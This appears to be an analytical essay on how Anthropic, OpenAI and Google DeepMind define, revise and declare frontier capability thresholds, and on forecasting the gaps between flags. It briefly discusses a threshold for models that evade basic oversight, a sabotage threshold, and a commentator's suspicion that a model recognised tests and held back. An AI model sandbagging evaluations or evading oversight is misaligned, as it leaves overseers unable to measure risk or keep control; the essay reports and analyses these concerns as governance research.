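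Google DeepMind comes closest to a uniform standard. In both biology and cyber, it asks whether a model adds expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI, though it gives no figure for "severe". On a security scale adapted from RAND's, it recommends level 2+ for weapons, cyber and manipulation, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for fully automated research. It evidently considers the theft of a model that automates research the most serious of these cases. In cyber, it thinks automated defences make higher security hard to justify.

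A developer can also cross some thresholds without a more capable model. Anthropic has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. An existing model could meet this definition if Anthropic gave it more access to the company's training systems. The date of the crossing would then reflect a change in how Anthropic uses AI rather than progress in the models.

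### How the lines have moved

Developers have revised their thresholds many times since 2023, in both directions.

| Date | Change | Effect on later flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops using replication as a trigger for ASL-3 and adds a threshold for AI research | Ends one possible flag and creates another |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits AI research into two levels | Creates more possible flags |
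| April 2025 | OpenAI drops its Low and Medium levels, removes persuasion and moves replication, nuclear and radiological risks to its research list | Leaves only High and Critical, in three domains |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy and drops the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher | Makes an AI research flag harder |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI must double progress, not researchers' productivity | Excludes an easier reading |
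| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds tracked capability levels for weapons and for stealth | Allows earlier findings in those areas |
| May 2026 | Anthropic narrows CB-2 to models that replace scarce experts, but lowers the harm required | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI progress must actually speed up | Excludes another easier reading |

OpenAI said it was removing Low and Medium because they had no operational role. That is a fair reason, since a model rated Medium could go on sale, as could one rated Low. But those levels had let outsiders follow a model's approach to High, and they are the only reason persuasion appears first in the record. Under the 2025 rules, GPT-4o could not have been rated borderline Medium in persuasion, so no domain would have been rated above the others.

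The most consequential change may have been to Anthropic's burden of proof. Its first policy specified tests in advance and set a sixfold safety buffer between its models and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one, and began requiring itself to show that each model was far enough below the threshold. This made a model more likely to be flagged when tests were inconclusive. Seven months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

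Google DeepMind changed its cyber threshold from a tenfold cost cut, measured against the AI tools of 2024, to expected severe harm, measured against a world without generative AI. The new baseline makes the threshold easier to reach, but the requirement for severe harm may make it harder. Google DeepMind (2025) described its September revision as sharpening the definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance.

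Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels of April 2026 are lower than its critical ones and cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the tracked level for weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack causing that degree of harm. Google DeepMind then assesses the risk and applies proportionate safeguards. A model reaches the other tracked level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. The phrase "cannot rule out" is part of the threshold here, though it usually describes weak evidence about whether a model has reached one.

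*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warnings but notes that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the company does not explain the difference.

Google has a tracked level for biology but not for cyber. A future Gemini model that was equally close to severe harm in both could therefore reach a tracked level in biology and no level in cyber. Google's later findings may put biology first only because biology has this extra, lower level.

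### The charge of moving the line

Several of these revisions came just before decisions they could affect. OpenAI published its new framework the day before its assessment of o3. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic also rewrote CB-2 two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. In July 2026 it revised its AI research threshold one week before the cut-off date for its August risk report. METR later thought it plausible that the models of that date had already crossed the threshold.

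This pattern is suggestive, but some of it would arise by chance, because Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026 while the leading companies released new models every few months. The content of each change is better evidence than its timing.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that "doubling" did not mean doubling researchers' productivity, a reading it said its February wording had allowed. Under that reading, the company might have had to declare the threshold met, because its staff had estimated in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 made them about twice as productive. Anthropic was still entitled to call the change a clarification, because it restored the meaning in an older policy, which had measured acceleration by the growth of effective compute rather than by how productive people felt.

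The July revision is more debatable. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without help from AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. Half of progress would then depend on AI, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's reason is that other factors might continue to slow progress as fast as AI speeds it up, so nobody should expect runaway acceleration. This makes sense for a threshold about speed, but the threshold would miss a developer that relied on AI for much of its research, even though that reliance could also weaken human oversight.

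Early thresholds were often poorly worded. Anthropic says it chose replication as a trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now says its AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Keeping a bad definition just to look consistent would make a company's tests less informative.

Two later decisions also suggest that developers do not always move a threshold before a model reaches it. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. It had begun a rewrite by August 2026, but it assessed Astra under the old Critical wording and found that the model met it. Anthropic made its AI research threshold stricter in the July revision and declared it met four months later.

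The consequences of crossing a threshold have weakened more clearly than the thresholds themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including the loss of this unilateral commitment to slow down or stop.

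Under its framework, OpenAI must still stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may also weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. In that case, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

A company has less reason to resist declaring a threshold met if doing so won't delay its work. Anthropic could declare its AI research threshold met in November 2026 without having to pause, whereas its biological declaration in 2025 required safeguards before release. Under its old commitments, Anthropic might have declared the research threshold met later, even with the same models.

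Developers could address much of the suspicion by testing the next model against both the old and new wording of a threshold. If Anthropic had said in June 2026 whether Mythos 5 met the previous version of CB-2, outsiders could have seen whether the revision changed the result.

### Measuring every domain on one scale

A common scale would make thresholds easier to compare, but the order would depend on which scale developers chose.

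Expected harm is the most natural measure, since thresholds are meant to prevent harm. It is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Another model adds a 10% chance each year of a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, or $1 billion in expected damage a year.

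To compare the two, we need to put deaths and money on the same scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU laws, counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident as severe harm. If we treat those figures as equivalent, which OpenAI does not claim, each death counts as $20 million. The biological model then adds $20 billion in expected harm, twenty times as much as the cyber model. But if the chance of the biological attack is 1 in 100,000, its expected harm falls to $200 million, less than the cyber model's $1 billion.

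Biology would probably come first on an expected-harm scale because its worst outcomes are so large, but the probabilities are too uncertain to be sure. Automated AI research is even harder to place because most of its harm would come through later models. The scale would also remove the need for a separate "cannot rule out" category, since doubt about a model's ability would lower the probability in the calculation.

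OpenAI's legal framework gives another reason to doubt that present thresholds track expected harm. For biology and cyber, its wording is almost the same as that of the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. But its floor for severe harm is $1 billion, compared with hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had derived its capability levels from the amount of harm, such a large difference in the floor should have changed them too.

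A second possible scale is the length of task a model can reliably complete, measured by how long the task would take an expert. Anthropic used a version of this in its autonomy checkpoint. On this scale, cyber and AI research would probably come before biology. By mid-2025, models were completing some hour-long software tasks but still struggled to finish designing a plasmid. Much biological work also involves waiting for cells to grow or handling materials, which a language model cannot handle without equipment.

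Task length is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. One correct answer about a failed experiment may save a novice months, even though an expert could have given it in ten minutes. A model can also work for eight hours on harmless software. Developers that ranked domains by task length would be slow to notice dangerous advice.

Developers could instead measure uplift to a fixed actor. For example, they might recruit people with a science degree, give half of them a model and the other half a fixed set of older tools, and compare how many in each group succeed at a realistic task. They could then set the threshold at the same improvement in every domain, such as a doubling of the success rate.

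Cyber might well come first on this scale. The biology laboratory trial with the models of summer 2025 found no clear benefit to novices, and its best estimate of the average improvement was well short of a doubling. In cyber, a model can write and run the code for a novice, so the novice's lack of skill matters less. Testing this prediction would require a cyber trial with a control group and comparable participants.

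The choice of actor would still matter. OpenAI judged in September 2024 that o1-preview could help experts with known biological threats, ten months before it treated any model as High for helping novices. This scale also could not cover replication, where there may be no person to help, and in AI research the actor would be the developer itself.

Uplift is nevertheless the most useful of these scales for comparing biology and cyber, because an experiment can measure it directly. Developers would still have to account for severity, since doubling a novice's chance of spreading a virus is far worse than doubling their chance of breaking into a small company. They could set the threshold at a lower uplift for biology and publish the reason. Outsiders would then know how much of biology's lead came from the models' abilities and how much from the developers' decision to be more careful.

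## What the observed gaps say about later thresholds

OpenAI treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025. It treated another as High in cyber 203 days later and rated a third Critical in cyber 208 days after that. These two similar gaps are a poor basis for predicting a new flag about every seven months, because the dates on which models actually crossed the thresholds are uncertain by months and the seven-month rule failed its most obvious test.

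### The gaps between flags

On 17 November 2026, a week after Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, fell short of that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It rated both models Critical in cyber and High in biology.

| From | To | Days between flags | Possible days between crossings |
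| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, biology (22 May 2025) | OpenAI, High biology (17 July 2025) | 56 | Unclear, and OpenAI may have been first by up to 36 days |
| OpenAI, High biology (17 July 2025) | OpenAI, High cyber (5 February 2026) | 203 | 107 to 295 |
| OpenAI, High cyber (5 February 2026) | OpenAI, Critical cyber (1 September 2026) | 208 | More than 0, up to 304 |
| OpenAI, High cyber (5 February 2026) | OpenAI, High AI self-improvement (17 November 2026) | 285 | 210 to 381 |
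| Anthropic, biology (22 May 2025) | Anthropic, AI research (10 November 2026) | 537 | At least 419, with no firm upper limit |

Each crossing happened after the last assessment that found models below the threshold and before the flag. The last column uses those two dates and assumes that every rating was correct, including the precautionary ones.

OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology on 16 April 2025, so its models crossed that threshold within the next 92 days. If they crossed it at the start of that period, and crossed the cyber threshold only on the day OpenAI flagged it, the gap was 295 days. If o3 was already above the biological threshold despite that rating, the gap could have been longer.

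The shortest possible gap depends on the date of the last model below High in cyber. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November 2025, before OpenAI had treated any model as High in cyber. Using November 1 as the date gives a minimum gap of 107 days. Any model that OpenAI found below High in December or January would raise that minimum.

It therefore means very little that OpenAI's two gaps are nearly equal. Gaps of 110 and 300 days would fit the ratings just as well as 203 and 208. GPT-5.6 Sol was not rated Critical, which would narrow the range for the second gap, but OpenAI did not report giving Sol the browser and operating-system tests it used for Astra. The table's count starts only at GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model rated High.

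Anthropic's 537 days are even harder to interpret. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so outsiders can date a crossing only roughly. In its August report, which covered models up to 15 July 2026, Anthropic found that the threshold for AI research had not been met, which gives the minimum of 419 days. But METR thought those models might already have crossed it. There is no firm maximum because Anthropic based its declaration on expected progress, and the doubling may not have happened yet.

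Anthropic could narrow these ranges by publishing a finding for each internal model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. With a finding for each, the company could have dated a threshold crossing to within a month or two.

### Testing the seven-month rule

On 5 February 2026, a forecaster using the rule would have added 203 days and predicted the next flag for 27 August. AI self-improvement was then the only one of OpenAI's three tracked domains without a High rating, so it was the natural candidate. But on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra's research debugging was still below the indicative threshold for High. The High rating came 82 days after the predicted date, making the gap 40% longer than the rule implied.

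The rule did much better on Critical in cyber, which OpenAI announced only five days after the predicted date. But this would count as a success only if the forecaster had named Critical cyber in advance. High self-improvement and Critical biology were also possible, and OpenAI still had not rated any model Critical in biology by 17 November. If the rule is scored against whichever of the three thresholds comes closest to the predicted date, it will look more accurate than it is.

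The November date may not be the date of the crossing either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as calling GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it is deploying externally, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier. OpenAI also writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. This may have affected the timing, because a pause in evaluation can delay a flag even if the model already has the ability.

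Even if the rule had passed this test, two gaps would be too few to estimate a rate. Suppose that OpenAI's first High flags arrive at random around a constant average rate. The gaps between the three flags were 203 and 285 days, which add up to 488 and average 244. Under this assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true average gap runs from

2 × 488 ÷ 11.14 ≈ 88 days

to

2 × 488 ÷ 0.484 ≈ 2,015 days,

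where 11.14 and 0.484 are the standard statistical cut-offs for two gaps. That is anything from three months to five and a half years. With only the first gap, the interval would run from 55 days to 22 years. If flags arrived more regularly, the interval would be narrower, but we can't learn from two gaps whether they do.

This series has also ended, because all three of OpenAI's tracked domains now have a High flag. Under the current framework, OpenAI's next new flag would have to be Critical in biology or AI self-improvement. The 208 days models took to become better hackers are no reason to expect either flag on 28 March 2027, another 208 days after Astra's Critical cyber rating.

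### Test scores

Test results were a better guide in the past. In April 2025, a forecaster relying on them would have correctly put biology before cyber in the order of OpenAI's first two High flags. OpenAI said its models were already close to the biological threshold. Its o3 model was much weaker at hacking. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested o3 for OpenAI, found that it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. According to OpenAI, Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

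No one could have used those scores to predict when the cyber flag would come. A forecaster extrapolating linearly from earlier results could easily have missed the jump in OpenAI's own hacking scores that autumn.

Critical biology shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose each new model improves by as much as Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| OpenAI's test | Sol | Astra | Threshold | Further gains of the same size needed |
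| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Entry of viruses into animal cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Packaging by altered virus shells | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 | No progress to extrapolate |

The threshold is two models away, fifteen models away or not getting closer, depending on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra made only a small net advance on these Critical tests, according to thezvi's reading of its system card.

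Outside evaluators disagreed about that model's biological abilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. OpenAI found more signs than in GPT-6 Astra that the model could tell when it was being tested, but this doesn't show that it underperformed. The evaluators may have measured different skills, as OpenAI and SecureBio seem to have done with the earlier Astra. If thezvi is right, scores could stay flat while the danger grows, and a forecast based on them would come too late.

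Scores in AI self-improvement changed faster. OpenAI used five tests for the High level, including finding the cause of failed experiments, writing faster code for its chips and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. thezvi calls the gain on the training-time test a huge jump and thinks models can quickly go from little help on a task to very helpful. OpenAI published its High rating 75 days after the Astra card, so even a forecaster who read every system card would have had little time between a below-threshold result and the High rating.

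### Task length and other common scales

The length of task that a model can complete is a smoother measure. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For o3, it was about an hour and a half. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 110 and 230 days.

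If a threshold required tasks of length *H*, and the best model could now manage length *h*, the wait would be

*D* × log₂(*H* ÷ *h*),

where *D* is the doubling time. A forecaster would first have to choose *D*. Starting from o3, the older rate implies tasks of about 9 hours by the middle of November 2026, and the newer one implies about 58 hours. The forum post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training through trial and feedback) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

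The larger problem is *H*, because no developer has said what task length would put a model at Critical. Misjudging *H* by a factor of four changes the wait by only two doublings, but two doublings take 220 days at the faster rate and 460 at the slower one, so the error could still be longer than the gaps between OpenAI's flags. Task length is also a more promising measure for self-improvement and autonomous cyber operations than for biology.

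OpenAI has proposed another scale, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. The company calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it, with other evaluations, to set shared capability thresholds. If developers spaced thresholds evenly on such a scale, the time between crossings would give some indication of how fast models are progressing, which it doesn't now.

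However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and that different companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's first model to reach Medium for weapons risk was o1-preview, its first reasoning model, so a measure that leaves out reasoning could miss the kind of change that has brought models closer to thresholds.

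### Expert forecasts

Experts could in principle combine all this evidence, but the prominent forecasts mostly concern automated research in general. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, starts from the possibility that AI agents will match human researchers on challenging, months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends hold. This possibility is too broad to use for predicting when OpenAI will rate a model Critical.

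Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year, thezvi reports. His forecast comes closest to the other way a model could meet Anthropic's AI research threshold, which is by being able to replace all the company's researchers.

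The projected date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If Claude leads 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, a straight line through those two points reaches half the work around February 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches it in October 2026. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to hand over.

Recent forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low. Thezvi notes that METR's own team, like Greenblatt, had not expected a substantial acceleration. Experts are still useful after one mistake in a fast-changing field, but the mistake is a reason to want wide ranges in their forecasts.

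For each threshold, a better survey would ask separately how likely models are to have the ability by a given date and how likely the company is to announce it by then. An expert might be confident that a model will soon replace scarce biologists but doubt that Anthropic will conclude that it has.

### Whether faster research will shorten the gaps

If AI speeds up research, models should reach later thresholds sooner. A gap of 200 days at Anthropic's pace before October 2025 would shrink to about 105 days with the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured. Across the range of speed-ups METR thought possible, the gap would be between 67 and 154 days.

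But we can't just divide the observed gaps by 1.9. OpenAI's later gaps fell entirely within the period of faster progress at Anthropic, so if OpenAI sped up too, those gaps already include some of the speed-up. The gap between OpenAI's High flags grew from 203 days to 285. This is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because High in AI self-improvement may have been a harder threshold for its models to reach.

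It isn't clear that OpenAI sped up as much as Anthropic. Thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's public index, so Anthropic's steeper trend may partly reflect catching up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

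What matters most for later gaps is whether the acceleration continues. Suppose the last gap was 200 days.

| Length of each new gap | Next three gaps, in days | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the one before | 200, 200, 200 | 600 |
| 80% of the one before | 160, 128, 102 | 390 |
| Half the one before | 100, 50, 25 | 175 |

In the last case, models would cross three thresholds in less time than they took to cross the previous one. METR's pilot study mentions economic models in which progress that would take many years at the current rate takes only months. METR found no major bottleneck in sight at Anthropic, but this finding is tentative because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

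Gaps probably can't keep shrinking at that rate, because some steps take time however good the researchers are. If training runs, tests and safety reviews take up 60 days of a 200-day gap and AI doesn't speed them up, doubling the pace of everything else shortens the gap to 130 days, and it could never fall below 60. Faster AI research also won't by itself produce the data a model needs to predict how a new virus behaves.

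Companies can also deliberately lengthen the gaps, as OpenAI did with its September pause and Anthropic with its six-week delay. The uncertainty about when models crossed a threshold could easily be larger than a short delay, so future flag dates are unlikely to show whether such measures worked.

### How much warning developers would have

Developers' own warnings have been the most specific, but the late ones left little time.

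| Warning | Flag | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI expects High biology in upcoming models (18 June 2025) | 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber in Astra (7 August 2026) | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |
| Anthropic "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold (2 November 2026) | 10 November 2026 | 8 days |
| Google thinks a model may reach its first cyber level within months (spring 2025) | None by October 2026 | More than 17 months so far |

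The next warning could concern biology. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6.2 system card that it was beginning to prepare for crossing its Critical threshold in biology, and was developing four scenarios to improve its threat models and safeguards. This is better evidence about the Critical biology threshold than the 208 days between two cyber ratings, though given Google's experience, it doesn't mean that a flag is weeks away.

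A developer can't build safeguards from scratch in less than a month. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards seven months after describing its plans for them. A developer that needs seven months has to start when test scores or task lengths suggest that a threshold is getting closer, even though it will sometimes prepare for a crossing that doesn't happen. If models now improve twice as fast, the developer would have to start while its models are further below the threshold.
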